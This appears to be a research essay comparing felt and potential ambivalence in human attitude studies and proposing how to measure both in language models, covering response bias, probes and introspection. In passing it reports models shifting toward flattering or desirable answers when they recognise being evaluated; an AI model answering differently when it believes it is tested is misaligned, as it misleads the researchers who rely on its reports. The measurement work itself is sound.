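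The joint tests are also inconclusive. After one month, inconsistency still weakened the link but felt ambivalence did not. After two months, only felt ambivalence weakened it. When one equation includes several related measures, small differences in the data can determine which of them reaches significance. Importance was the only rating that moderated the link in every joint test, and it was also the strongest predictor of stability.

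Attitudes predicted compliance much better when they were stable. An extra point of attitude multiplied the odds of perfect compliance by about 2.5 among people with stable attitudes and by about 1.6 among the rest. This makes sense, because people can't act on an attitude they no longer hold. Instability could also explain why people who felt torn acted less in line with their earlier attitudes. When the researchers took stability into account, the moderating effect of felt ambivalence shrank by about half and was no longer significant, although the shrinkage could itself be due to chance.

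All of this evidence relies on people's own reports of what they did, at a time when compliance was a public duty. Conner and colleagues also warn that attitudes toward such contested habits may work differently from attitudes toward other things.

### Earlier evidence for indirect measures

The results conflict with a 2008 review by Conner himself and Christopher Armitage. In it, they concluded that operative measures of ambivalence, which researchers compute from other answers, moderated both the stability of attitudes and their link to behaviour more consistently than felt ambivalence did. One possible reason is that people who feel torn reconsider their attitude, and sometimes their behaviour. Some may settle the conflict soon after the first survey and act on a firm view by the second, in which case felt ambivalence would be a poor guide to how they behave.

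Potential ambivalence failed the behaviour test in the pandemic study, but it has passed that test when measured with the classic split scales. In the first study of *Moderator effects of attitudinal ambivalence on attitude-behaviour relationships*, Conner, Sparks and colleagues found that attitudes were less closely related to later behaviour when split-scale ambivalence was higher. The measure based on opposed thoughts and feelings has a weaker record. It moderated the link between attitudes and behaviour in only one of three earlier studies by Conner's group, so the 2022 failure may be specific to this measure. Split scales can also register a conflict between two beliefs, such as that masks protect people but hinder conversation, while a single rating from useless to useful averages the two together.

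Even the favourable results are open to a statistical objection. In *The Moderator Effect That Wasn't There*, Ullrich, Schermelleh-Engel and Böttcher (2008) argue that analyses using a single ambivalence index confuse its effects with those of the positive and negative ratings used to calculate it. Locke and Braun found this problem when they used ambivalence to predict behaviour directly, and it can also make ambivalence appear to be a moderator when it is not.

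Suppose that hardly anyone sees anything bad in exercise, so the negative rating N is close to 0. Attitude, P − N, is then roughly P, and the similarity-intensity index is roughly −P/2. Their product, which is the term that tests for moderation, is roughly −P²/2. If only enthusiasts exercise much, behaviour rises faster at the top of the positive scale than at the bottom, which gives the product a negative coefficient. Ambivalence would then appear to weaken the link between attitude and behaviour, even though these people have almost no conflict. Felt ambivalence avoids the arithmetical part of this problem because researchers don't compute it from P and N.

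Bassili's 1996 experiments are the usual evidence that operative measures are better in general. According to Miller and Peterson, he used both operative measures and self-assessments to gauge how extreme people's attitudes were, how ambivalent they were, and how easily they came to mind. He combined the three operative measures into one index and the three self-assessments into another. The operative index better predicted whether people would resist counterarguments and whether their attitudes would remain stable.

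That result concerns groups of measures, and ambivalence may have contributed little to it. Luttrell, Petty and Briñol (2020), in *The Interactive Effects of Ambivalence and Certainty on Political Opinion Stability*, list Bassili's study among those that found no link between ambivalence and lower stability. They also credit him with evidence that people who were more certain of their attitudes had more stable ones. Koriat and Adiv (2011) cite him for the finding that certainty and speed of response were among the best predictors of stability. Certainty is self-reported, so a simple self-report did well even in the work that most strongly favours operative measures.

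*Ambivalence about Social Welfare* (Gainous, 2008) tested measures of ambivalence against its expected causes rather than its expected effects. It used a telephone survey of 607 Florida voters to examine how well conflicts among people's values, and among their feelings about social groups, explained each of two direct and two operative measures. These conflicts best explained the measure based on separate positive and negative ratings. This supports using such ratings to record conflicting considerations, but a measure that reflects its causes well may still predict behaviour poorly.

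A measure that predicts whether attitudes last may not predict behaviour, and vice versa. Armitage and Conner reported in 2000 that ambivalence was unrelated to stability, even though ambivalent attitudes predicted behaviour less well. Across six studies that Cooke and Sheeran reviewed in 2004, ambivalence had a real but small average effect on the link between attitudes and behaviour.

Testing both measures in one equation can also mislead if one kind of ambivalence affects behaviour through the other. Ng and colleagues cite evidence that felt ambivalence mediates at least part of the effect of potential ambivalence on how consistently people act on their attitudes. If mixed evaluations make people feel torn, and feeling torn makes them act less consistently on their attitudes, then controlling for felt ambivalence removes part of the effect of potential ambivalence. Potential ambivalence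 could then show a weak effect in a joint test even if mixed evaluations matter.

### The part played by certainty

The results on stability may conflict because ambivalence matters more for some attitudes than for others. Luttrell and colleagues tested this with a telephone survey in which registered Florida voters said whether they were pro-choice or pro-life, in early 1999 and again that June. Of the 418 people with usable answers both times, 104 gave a different answer the second time, and 41 of those switched from one side to the other.

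In the first survey, voters also rated how much they agreed that they sometimes had "mixed feelings and beliefs" about abortion, and how well the word "torn" described them. The two ratings correlated at .46, and both predicted change. Among voters of average certainty, those who scored one standard deviation higher on mixed feelings and beliefs had about 50 per cent higher odds of changing their answer, and those who scored one standard deviation higher on feeling torn had nearly 90 per cent higher odds.

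Being mixed predicted a changed answer much more strongly among voters who were surer that their views were correct. Among the most certain, each extra point on the five-point "mixed" scale multiplied the odds of a changed answer by about 1.5. Among voters one standard deviation below average in certainty, being mixed made no detectable difference. Feeling torn predicted change about equally well regardless of certainty.

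Luttrell and colleagues explain why confident people can waver more by what comes to mind when they answer. A person with reasons on both sides may think mainly of one side in January and of the other in June. If they trust whatever comes to mind, their answer will change with it. The same trust keeps a person's answer stable when all their reasons favour one side.

Experiments on persuasion support this account. In *A new look at the consequences of attitude certainty*, Clarkson, Tormala and Rucker (2008) found that raising people's certainty made those with one-sided attitudes harder to persuade and those with ambivalent attitudes easier to persuade. Luttrell and colleagues studied students' views on organic food, alcohol and Mitt Romney, and found that among relatively ambivalent people, greater certainty went with more attitude change. The Florida voters showed only a weak trend of this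 kind, which chance could explain.

Both questions in the Florida survey asked people to describe their own attitude, so the survey does not cleanly compare felt and potential ambivalence. Luttrell and colleagues treat "mixed" as a stand-in for potential ambivalence, but Priester and Petty used the same word in one of their three questions about felt ambivalence. The student studies are more helpful. In them, certainty changed the effect of having mixed reactions but did not reliably change the effect of feeling conflicted. If that holds generally, studies could find that potential ambivalence has a large effect on stability among people who are confident in their views and no effect among people who are unsure.

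People can also change their answer without changing their attitude. Someone who would rate a policy's good side 8 and its bad side 7 in both surveys could still support it in one and oppose it in the other. Luttrell and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish this kind of fluctuation from a real change of attitude in their data. Repeating the split scales in the second survey would help, since the two ratings would stay the same if only the answer had fluctuated and would change if the attitude had changed.

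Neither felt nor potential ambivalence is consistently the better predictor in the human research. Felt ambivalence predicted stability better in the pandemic study, which used only a crude measure of potential ambivalence, while the 2008 review favours operative measures for both stability and behaviour. Which measure predicts better seems to depend on the outcome, how certain people are and how the researcher turns ratings into a score. A fairer comparison would give the same people full split scales and felt questions on topics that divide them, and would observe their behaviour instead of asking them about it.

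## How both measures could be given to a language model

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have given a language model both split scales and a direct question about conflict for the same objects. Existing experiments on models compare other pairs of direct and indirect measures, so they are only partial evidence on whether felt and potential ambivalence diverge in models as they do in people. A direct test would need few resources and could reuse most of the design of the human studies.

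So far, AI research has drawn on the ambivalence formulas mainly to detect mixed feelings in people. *Audio-Text Cross-Attention with Psycholinguistic Support Features for Ambivalence/Hesitancy Recognition* (2026) cites the similarity-intensity index as a reason for a recognition system to score positive and negative content separately, but the attitudes belong to the people, not the system.

Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) came closer to the missing test in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*. They gave five models about 900 questions on which people disagree, such as whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music. Each model first answered directly and could choose a neutral answer. It then scored a written argument for each side separately, from 0 to 10. Models were generally more neutral in their direct answers than in their scores.

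But Radharapu and colleagues counted a pair of scores as neutral whenever the two were equal. Two weak cases therefore looked the same as two strong ones, which is the problem split scales were meant to solve. The scores also measured how helpful, accurate and detailed each text was, and a model can score a case highly without favouring its conclusion. The researchers also didn't ask the models how conflicted they were.

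Asking a model how torn it feels doesn't presuppose that it feels anything. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) review psychological testing of models in *Large language model psychometrics* and treat a model's traits as systematic patterns in its responses. Felt ambivalence can likewise mean only how torn a model reports being.

### The questions and the scoring

A researcher would start with a hundred or more attitude objects, from one-sided to evenly mixed. They should include everyday things as well as political issues, just as Priester and Petty mixed abortion with wall paint. The questions could look like this:

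| Measure | Possible wording, answered from 0 to 9 |
|---|---|
| Positive rating | Ignoring anything bad about zoos, how good are their good sides? |
| Negative rating | Ignoring anything good about zoos, how bad are their bad sides? |
| Felt ambivalence | How conflicted are you about zoos? (also "how mixed" and "how indecisive") |
| Overall rating | All things considered, how bad or good are zoos? |

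The instructions should specify whose view the model should give. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) uses two versions, one telling the model to answer "as yourself" and the other to simulate a typical person. The test needs the first version, but the second is a useful comparison.

Each question should be asked in a separate session. If a model can see that it has just rated zoos 7 for their good sides and 6 for their bad sides, it can work out that "quite conflicted" is the consistent reply when asked how conflicted it feels. The same risk applies to statements of intention. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) has models rate statements such as "I intend to follow independent judgement consistently", and a model that can still see its rating can fit its later answers to it.

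The researcher should then repeat every question with different wordings, answer orders and scale directions, because models are sensitive to all three. Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, asked four families of models factual and opinion questions. For each question, they measured the share of versions that produced the most common answer. On opinion questions, this share averaged .89 when they paraphrased the instructions and .33 when they shuffled the answer options. Factual answers were steadier, at .94 and .49. A figure as low as .33 could arise if models often chose an option for its position rather than its content.

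Even trivial changes to a survey question can change a model's answer. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) used 6 to 20 paraphrases of each question and found that answers sometimes changed with the capitalisation of "God" or the spelling of "organisation". *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that rewording the question and reversing its five-point scale moved models' ratings by an average of 1.05 points for tweets and 0.81 for news. Both changes were made together, so the figures don't show which had the larger effect. Software such as *QSTN* (2025) can automatically reverse the answer order and add or remove a middle option.

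There are two ways to score an answer. The researcher can let the model produce a digit, repeat the question many times and average the results. With access to the model's probabilities, the researcher can calculate that average directly. Andersen and Dichas (2026), in *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, did this with six open models and a questionnaire on moral values. They took the probability p of each digit k from 1 to 6, rescaled these probabilities to sum to 1, and calculated:

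score = Σ k × p(k)

A model that gives 4 a probability of .5, 5 a probability of .3 and 6 a probability of .2 scores 4.7. (The scales in the table stop at 9 because some models write 10 as two separate digits, so the first digit would not distinguish it from 1.)

The calculated score has two drawbacks. Rescaling hides refusals, because it produces a score even when the model would almost certainly have begun with a disclaimer, so the researcher should also report how much of the original probability fell on digits. The score also hides how widely the probability is spread. A model that is equally likely to answer 1 or 8 gets the same score, 4.5, as one that is equally likely to answer 4 or 5. The spread is worth recording, but it isn't a measure of ambivalence, because it may only reflect uncertainty about how to read the question.

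Finally, the researcher separately averages each object's positive and negative ratings across all versions and computes the similarity-intensity index from the two averages. Computing the index for each session and then averaging would make balanced objects look less ambivalent than they are. Even when an object's positive and negative sides are truly equal, random error makes individual pairs of ratings differ, and the index subtracts that difference.

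### An invented example

The ratings below are invented. They stand for one model's average answers about four objects.

| Object | Positive | Negative | Similarity-intensity index | Felt ambivalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public libraries | 8 | 1 | −2.5 | 2 |
| Nuclear power | 7 | 6 | 5.5 | 2 |
| Zoos | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5 |
| Leaf blowers | 3 | 6 | 1.5 | 3 |

Nuclear power has the highest potential ambivalence in the table (6.5 − 1 = 5.5), but the model's rating of felt ambivalence is no higher for it than for libraries. Both measures are high for zoos.

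Across the four objects, the index and felt ambivalence correlate at .45, almost the same as the pooled human figure of .44. This similarity is uninformative with so few objects, because the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −.9 to almost 1. With a hundred objects, a correlation of .44 would have an interval from about .27 to .59. That would rule out both no relation and near-perfect agreement in the observed scores, though the researcher would still have to correct for random error.

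### Objects, models or repeated runs

The example correlates the scores across objects within a single model to test whether the model reports more conflict about the objects it rates as more mixed. This is the closest match to Priester and Petty's design, since they removed each student's average level before correlating the scores.

Other human studies compare people with each other. Newby-Clark and colleagues asked whether students with more mixed ratings of capital punishment felt more torn about it than other students did. The equivalent for language models is a correlation across models for one object. Two scores could be almost unrelated across objects within every model and still correlate strongly across models, if some models give high answers to everything.

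It is also unclear how many separate respondents a group of models contains. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, counted different sizes of the same model as separate respondents because each is a distinct trained system, but they acknowledge that what counts as an individual among models is an open question. Models from one family may share much of their training, so fifty of them could provide much less independent evidence than fifty people.

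The third possibility is to correlate the scores across repeated runs of the same model on the same object. The equivalent in people is asking the same person at different times. Pauer and colleagues cite evidence that feelings of conflict about food and personal goals come and go even while potential ambivalence is fairly stable. Unlike a person, who carries a mood or a recent conversation from one question to the next, a model carries nothing over into a fresh session. Andersen and Dichas had this problem when they tried to recover the relations between questionnaire items by sampling from each item's probabilities, and the covariances shrank towards zero.

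A zero correlation across independent runs therefore results from the design. To get a meaningful result, the researcher would have to give matching runs something in common, such as the same newspaper article before each question, and correlate the scores across articles. Plain repetition still helps estimate how much of each score is random error.

### Habits of answering that distort the scores

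Some models tend to give high or low answers whatever the question. Meyer and colleagues measured this tendency with a personality questionnaire that contains opposing items, such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". Among about 21,000 people, those who agreed more with one kind of item agreed less with the other, and the correlations for the five traits ran from −.69 to −.82. Among 56 models, those that agreed more with one kind also agreed more with the other, with correlations from .61 to .81. Meyer and colleagues calculate that response bias accounts for 81 to 90 per cent of the systematic variation between models, compared with 9 to 16 per cent between people. Commercial models were less biased than open ones, but still biased.

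Split scales have a serious problem if a model adds the same number of points, b, to every rating. Its positive and negative ratings become P + b and N + b. The difference between them stays the same, and so does the model's overall leaning. But their average rises by b, which raises the similarity-intensity index of ambivalence by the same amount.

The effect of this bias on the correlation depends on whether scores are compared within one model or across models. If the model in the example added one point to every answer, all four index scores and all four felt scores would rise by one, and the correlation would still be .45. Across models, the same habit would make the two measures appear to agree even if they were otherwise unrelated. If bias made up 80 per cent of the variation in both scores and nothing else connected them, they would correlate at .80. No one has measured that share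 for questions about ambivalence, but given Meyer and colleagues' figures, comparing scores within one model is much safer.

Reversed questions make it possible to estimate the bias and remove it. Besides asking how conflicted the model is, the researcher can ask how clear and one-sided its view is. With F for the first answer, R for the second and m for the midpoint of the scale, Meyer and colleagues' formulas are:

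corrected score = m + (F − R)/2

bias = (F + R)/2 − m

If a model answers 6 to the first question and 5 to the second on a scale from 0 to 9, its corrected score is 5 and its bias is 1. The split scales also need reversed versions, such as "how far do zoos lack good sides?"

Reversing the numbers, so that 0 means "extremely", addresses a different problem, a bias towards particular digits. Andersen and Dichas asked each question with the scale in both directions and averaged the results. They also used two control questions with obvious answers to check whether a model was responding to the content. Three of the six models passed with the normal scale. One of these, Qwen3-8B, had a 99 per cent chance of passing, which fell to 30 per cent when they reversed the scale. An ambivalence test could include similar control questions, such as one about being robbed, which should get a low positive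 rating in any version.

Reversed questions are also necessary because the direction of the bias is hard to predict. The models in Meyer and colleagues' sample erred in both directions. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested five models for the human tendency to say yes, using questions about legal texts that were asked first as a choice between two options and then in yes-or-no form. In English, GPT-4o chose the first option 2,129 times out of 3,394 in the neutral, two-option form, but only 1,249 times when choosing it meant saying yes. The other four models also chose it less often when it meant saying yes.

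The counts don't quite support Braun's conclusion that models lean towards "no" whatever it means. When Braun asked whether the model disagreed with the first option, "no" meant choosing that option, and GPT-4o answered "no" only 1,476 times. All five models moved away from the first option in both forms of the question, perhaps partly because the neutral question always named it first. Whatever the reason, researchers can't assume that models say yes too often.

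Training can also teach a model to avoid taking sides. *MillStone* (2025) found that Claude Opus 4 often refused to take a position on controversial issues when asked, while other models rarely did. In *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs* (2026), a Claude model declines to take a stance on abortion because "reasonable people disagree." A model with this habit might say that it has no opinions and therefore feels no conflict about any political topic. If it has also learned to present both sides fairly, it might rate the good and bad sides of every policy about equally. It would then score low on felt ambivalence and high on potential ambivalence for every policy, and both scores would reflect a rule about how to answer.

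*Advising or Convincing?* (Pradhan, Fore and colleagues, 2026) shows that models with similarly neutral answers can have different stances. Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer 30B both avoided a verdict in about 88 per cent of their replies to users asking about public policy. When the researchers forced them to choose a side, Muse took a strong position on 73 per cent of the questions and Sonnet on 4 per cent. An ambivalence test should therefore include a forced choice and treat refusals as missing answers, not as zeros or midpoints. It should also report political topics separately, because the six models in this study were most neutral on public policy and pushed their own views hardest on moral dilemmas.

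A model may also give whichever answer makes a good impression. On a divisive issue that could be "I see both sides", and on cruelty it could be a firm condemnation. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) had nine models play 50 invented characters and complete a personality questionnaire twice, once honestly and once to make the best possible impression. On ordinary rating scales, scores on all five traits shifted in the flattering direction in all nine models. When the models instead compared pairs of equally desirable statements, only 4 of the 45 shifts were statistically significant.

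Because the researchers told the models to make a good impression, the experiment shows how easily answers can shift, but not how much they shift by default. Using the same two instructions with questions about conflict would show whether those answers shift too. If they do, the model could be asked to choose between "I am torn about zoos" and an equally respectable statement of a clear view, though this format recovered the characters' intended personalities somewhat less accurately.

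Models may also answer differently when they recognise a test. *The Personality Trap* (2026) describes earlier evidence that several families of models moved towards desirable personality scores once they could infer they were being evaluated. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) warns that consistent answers may come from recognising the questionnaire. Priester and Petty's questions have been in print since 1996, so models may recognise them. A careful test would add newly written versions and place some of them inside ordinary tasks, such as helping somebody plan a zoo trip.

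### When two kinds of question simply disagree

Even with all these controls, a low correlation might have nothing to do with ambivalence, because a model can also give incompatible answers to two kinds of question about the same objects when the subject is unrelated to ambivalence.

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six models a description of a customer's preferences and asked two kinds of question, each in a fresh session. The first was the most the customer would pay for a single flight, apartment or hotel room. The second was how much the price of one offer would have to change before the customer was indifferent between it and another.

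The answers to the two kinds of question should be consistent. If a customer would pay up to $300 for one hotel room and $360 for another, and both cost $250, the price of the second would have to rise by $60 to make the offers equally attractive. Ford and colleagues made 48 such comparisons for each model. Depending on the model, the answers differed by more than chance would explain in 42 to 88 per cent of the comparisons, and clearly favoured opposite offers in one to six of the 48.

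The researchers also searched for the single set of values that best fitted all of a model's answers. For flights and apartments, the typical remaining error averaged between 2 and 6 per cent of the listed price. For hotels it was between 19 and 45 per cent, but the two ranges are not directly comparable because the hotel comparisons had a different structure. Ford and colleagues used only one wording for each kind of question, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement came from the wording. The models were also judging for a customer, not stating their own preferences.

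The audit shows that the ambivalence test needs a second pair of measures that ought to agree. The overall rating in the list of questions can be compared with the difference between the split ratings, since the two correlate strongly in people (.82 among Riketta's students). If a model's correlation between these is also about .8, but its correlation between potential and felt ambivalence is only .4, the gap probably has something to do with ambivalence. If both correlations are about .4, the model's answers may just depend heavily on the type of question.

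### Which score predicts what the model does

The next step is to test which score better indicates a stable disposition. One way is to give the model a forced choice about each object, such as whether cities should have zoos, in 30 different wordings and count how often its answer differs from its most common answer. Repeating a single wording would probably reveal less. When Pradhan and colleagues asked each forced-choice question six times, the answers split evenly in only 13 of 1,320 combinations of model and question.

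This comparison favors potential ambivalence. When a model's positive and negative ratings of an object are nearly equal, its answers about the object will tend to change simply because it hardly leans either way, and the index of potential ambivalence already includes the difference between the two ratings. The researcher should therefore first predict the changes from the size of that difference alone, and count either ambivalence score as informative only if adding it improves the prediction.

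The second outcome should come from a task in which the model has to use its stance without stating it. Pradhan and colleagues' advice task would work well. In one session, a user asks for help with a decision while leaning towards one side, and in another session a user leans the other way. Two other models score each reply from −4 to +4, with positive numbers for the side that the model being tested picked in the forced choice.

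Suppose a reply scores +3 when the user leans towards the model's side and −1 when the user leans against it. The average, +1, measures how much the model's own stance influenced the advice, and half the difference, 2, measures the influence of the user's lean. If ambivalence weakens a model's stance as it can in people, the average should be closer to zero for objects with higher ambivalence scores.

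This comparison also has to be made within one model, because training largely sets the overall level of influence. On public policy, Grok 4.6 tended to push its own position, while GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.8-27B and Ministral 14B mostly followed the user. If a model always follows the user, neither ambivalence score can predict its advice.

A related experiment suggests the effects may be small. Qi and Lerman (2026), in *Confident but Conflicted*, asked models for their stance on 12 health claims and then challenged them with contrary evidence. In two open models, they compared the model's stated confidence with how concentrated its answer probabilities were. The mismatch between the two correlated with the size of the later change of stance at .18 in Qwen3.5-9B, but only at .04 in Llama-3.3-70B. How much the challenge changed the spread of probabilities correlated with the change of stance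 at .12 in Qwen and .19 in Llama. If ambivalence scores correlate with changes of stance at only .18, a test would need about 240 objects for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect.

### What would count as a human-like gap

In a human-like result, felt and potential ambivalence would have a correlation across objects of .2 to .5 that random error can't explain, and the overall rating would agree much more closely with the difference between the split ratings. The correlation should also rise when both sides are in the model's context. To test this, the researcher could collect split ratings in ordinary sessions and ask about conflict in new sessions that open with a text describing both sides, without any numbers. Felt ambivalence should then correlate more strongly with the earlier ratings than it does after an unrelated text. Giving the model a reason to distrust the source of one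 side should reduce the conflict it reports, even if its split ratings don't change.

The two measures would not diverge if their correlation came close to 1 after correction for random error. If both scores had a reliability of .8, an observed correlation of .75 would be enough, since .75/.8 is about .94. Both scores should then also move together when the researcher changes the preceding text. This would not show that the model feels conflict, because it could base how much conflict it reports on the same good and bad points that determine its ratings.

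Other results would show a divergence unlike the human one. A model might report the same low level of conflict about everything while its split ratings varied widely, or report less conflict about the objects it rated as more mixed. Its reports might also describe how divided the public is. The researcher could check this by asking, in separate sessions, how torn a typical person would be about each object. If the model's reports about itself followed those estimates more closely than its own split ratings, they would mainly reflect the topic's reputation. This is plausible because *Don't Ask* (2026) found that models' ratings of their own states were only weakly specific to themselves and also tracked their ratings of the user.

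## Self-ratings compared with a model's internal activations

Ratings, forced choices and advice all depend on what a model writes. With an open model, whose inner workings anyone can inspect, researchers can also compare a self-rating with the model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of activations, which later layers use to choose the next token.

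Many concepts correspond to directions in a model's activations. For example, activations shift one way when a text is cheerful and the opposite way when it is gloomy. A probe is such a direction, found by training, and its score estimates how strongly a concept is present. This score is a more independent check on a self-rating than split scales are, because it doesn't require asking the model anything.

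In *Don't Ask*, Nicolas Martorell and Bruno Bianchi of the University of Buenos Aires used probes to check how well models rate how happy, interested, focused and impulsive they are at a given moment. Answering "how conflicted are you?" requires the same kind of rating, although these four states are not attitudes and none of them is ambivalence.

### How the probes were built

Martorell and Bianchi used eight open models with between 1 and 27 billion parameters, the numbers set during training. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, played the user in 100 ten-turn conversations with each. Sixty of the topics were everyday, such as sourdough baking. The researchers wrote the other forty to bring out a particular state, with titles such as "Another rejected application" and "Data-entry backlog".

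After every reply, the researchers asked the model, "could you rate how happy you are right now, from 0 to 9?" They removed the question and answer, so the conversation continued as if nobody had asked. They asked about the other three states in the same way, each time from the same point. They calculated each rating from the model's probabilities for the ten digits, as Andersen and Dichas did with their moral questionnaire.

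To build the happiness probe, the researchers had each model answer 20 neutral questions, such as what photosynthesis is, once under instructions to be deeply happy and once under instructions to be deeply sad. They averaged the activations over each reply and compared the two sets:

direction = (average when happy − average when sad) / average variance within the two sets

They did this for each number in the list and then scaled the direction to a length of 1. To get a probe score, they multiplied each activation by the matching number in the direction and added the products. If a model had only two activations per token, a direction of (0.8, 0.6) and activations of (2, 1) would give a score of 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2.

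A probe can detect something other than the intended concept, so Martorell and Bianchi tested theirs in two ways. First, they steered the models by adding the probe's direction to the activations while the models wrote. To test happiness, for example, they steered one reply towards it and another away from it, then asked a separate model which sounded happier. Across the 32 combinations of model and state, the separate model chose correctly between 63 and 97 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Second, they told the models to reply in, for example, the happiest or saddest way possible, deleted the instruction and scored the reply with the probe. The scores differed as expected in all 32 combinations, and clearly in 31.

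Both tests concern how a reply sounds. Martorell and Bianchi accept that their probes may measure the mood a text expresses rather than a separate state. If so, a mismatch between probe and rating would show that the rating doesn't follow the mood of the reply the model has just written. The rating could still follow some other state that the probes miss.

### Before and after the question

Earlier comparisons read the probes only after the researcher asked for a rating. Martorell and Bianchi also read them before the question. Their "before" score is the probe's average over the reply just before the question, and their "after" score is the probe's reading when the model is about to write its rating.

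The table shows averages over the eight models, with associations and shifts in standard deviations. Associations are slopes adjusted for drift over the conversation. The shift is the difference between the probe's value after the question and its value at the same point in the next ordinary turn.

| State rated | Association with probe before question | Association with probe after question | Average shift in probe after question |
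|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | .11 | .33 | −2.8 |
| Interested | .02 | .27 | −5.3 |
| Focused | .03 | .09 | −1.1 |
| Impulsive | .03 | .09 | +3.0 |

Ratings were only weakly related to the model's internal state before the question. The association was positive and statistically significant in 13 of the 32 cases, and in those the probe explained an average of 2.0 per cent of the variation in ratings. After the question, the association was positive and significant in 19 cases, and in those the probe explained 13.6 per cent. Including only the significant cases inflates both figures. Across all 32 cases, the probe explained 1.0 per cent before the question and 8.4 per cent after it.

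Over a whole conversation, the rating and the earlier state often moved in opposite directions. In Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, self-rated interest rose by 2.2 points from the first turn to the last, while the interest probe's reading fell by 0.6 standard deviations.

The "before" score averages a whole reply, while the "after" score comes from a single token, which could explain the difference. But the associations were also weak, from .02 to .14, when Martorell and Bianchi read a single token at the start of the earlier reply. Because "right now" in the question could refer to the moment of asking, they also asked how the model had felt while writing its last response. The association with the earlier state rose slightly for three of the four states but never exceeded .11.

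Asking about happiness or another state shifted the probe scores by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, up or down. Asking about the length of the previous response shifted them just as much. Probe scores at the start of consecutive ordinary replies had a median correlation of .50, but the score after a question about a state correlated at only .12 with the score at the start of the next ordinary reply.

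Some of this shift may come from the answer format rather than mood. Every question ended with an instruction to output only a number. The researchers had trained the "bored" end of the interest probe by telling models to keep their replies minimal, so a model about to write a single digit may score as bored on that probe. This would help explain why interest fell most, and why a question about length had the same effect as a question about feelings.

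However, the average shift cannot explain why the ratings were related to the later scores. The probe scores had shifted just as much after the length question, but their association with the mood ratings was only .01 to .07. The earlier conversation also still mattered after the question. The correlation between the ratings and the "after" scores grew from .14 in the first turn to .30 in the last four, which would be hard to explain otherwise.

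### What the rating draws on

The closer match after the question may be circular, because the probe measures the same computation that produces the digit. A high happiness score may partly reflect that the model is about to write an 8. Steering helps here because the researcher changes the activations and measures the effect on the rating. Martorell and Bianchi steered the models along each probe throughout the conversation, the question and the answer. The rating changed significantly in the expected direction in 25 of the 32 cases, and in the opposite direction in two. The average difference in rating between steering away from a state and steering towards it was 2.1 points for happiness and about one point for each of the other states.

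Pushing a model's activations in any direction can change its answers, so the researchers also tried 20 random directions in the two smallest Llama models. The probe's direction had a larger effect than all 20 in only four of eight cases. In the smallest model, one random direction moved the rating by almost four points. Some of the 25 successes may therefore have little to do with what the probe measures.

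Another experiment, in Llama 3.2 3B, varied when steering was applied. Steering only the preceding reply barely changed the ratings, even though it moved the probe score for that reply by 9 to 16 times its usual standard deviation. Steering only from the question onwards produced 68 to 104 per cent of the full effect. For focus, however, steering everything before the question produced 29 per cent of the full effect. These results are the most direct evidence that a rating depends on activations that arise while the model processes the question, but they come from one small model.

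The ratings also weren't specific to the state being rated. A rating matched its own probe better than the other three in only 9 of the 32 cases, and about 8 would be expected by chance. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the happiness rating had an association of .77 with the interest probe and only .10 with the happiness probe. However, on a finer measure, which counts how much better or worse each probe matched than the others, the ratings did match their own probes better than chance would predict.

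Self-ratings of the four states tended to rise and fall together, with an average correlation of .23, but the probe scores for those states did not. The response bias that Meyer and colleagues measured would produce this pattern. A model's answer to "How conflicted are you?" might also reflect that bias or a general signal of something unpleasant.

Larger models did better in some respects. Their ratings of different states were less alike, and their self-ratings differed more from their ratings of the user. But from 1 to 27 billion parameters, the ratings didn't track the state before the question any better or become more specific to the right probe. All eight models were small by the standards of late 2026, and the researchers ran them in a compressed form that may have affected both measures. The researchers also used only one wording for each state and didn't let the models reason before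 answering, so a larger model that could reason first might do better.

### Evidence that models can report internal states

Other experiments suggest that models have at least some access to their own activations. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, which makes Claude, describes one. Lindsey told models that he might inject a "thought" into their activations, then did so on only some trials. The models sometimes noticed the injection and named the concept. Claude Opus 4.1 did this with a direction for text in capital letters. It reported something unusual immediately, so it could not have worked out what had changed from anything it had already written.

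*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) uses a similar test. Its prompt tells the model that half the trials include an injected thought and then asks, "Do you detect an injected thought?" According to a summary by Ferrara, the study traced detection to a circuit in which some features produce "no" by default and others suppress them when there is evidence of an injection.

These tests should be easier for a model than rating its mood, because the researcher chooses the signal, can make it strong, and warns the model that it may be there. In an ordinary conversation, the state arises by itself, and nothing in the prompt suggests where to look.

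Behaviour provides another kind of evidence. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own answers to hypothetical questions. Each model predicted its answers better than a second model trained on the first model's outputs did. This result would be expected if a model's behaviour depended on something only it can access. But *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), by Song, Hu and Mahowald, points out that a model may predict itself better because its training data and built-in tendencies differ from the other model's, without examining anything internal.

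Song, Lederman and colleagues propose in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that a correct self-report should count as introspection only if the model's method is more reliable than any method a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. They asked models about their own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. The models could seem to introspect under a looser definition but failed this test. By the same standard, if an outside model could predict from the topic alone how conflicted another model will say it is, the answer provides no evidence that the model has special access to its own ambivalence.

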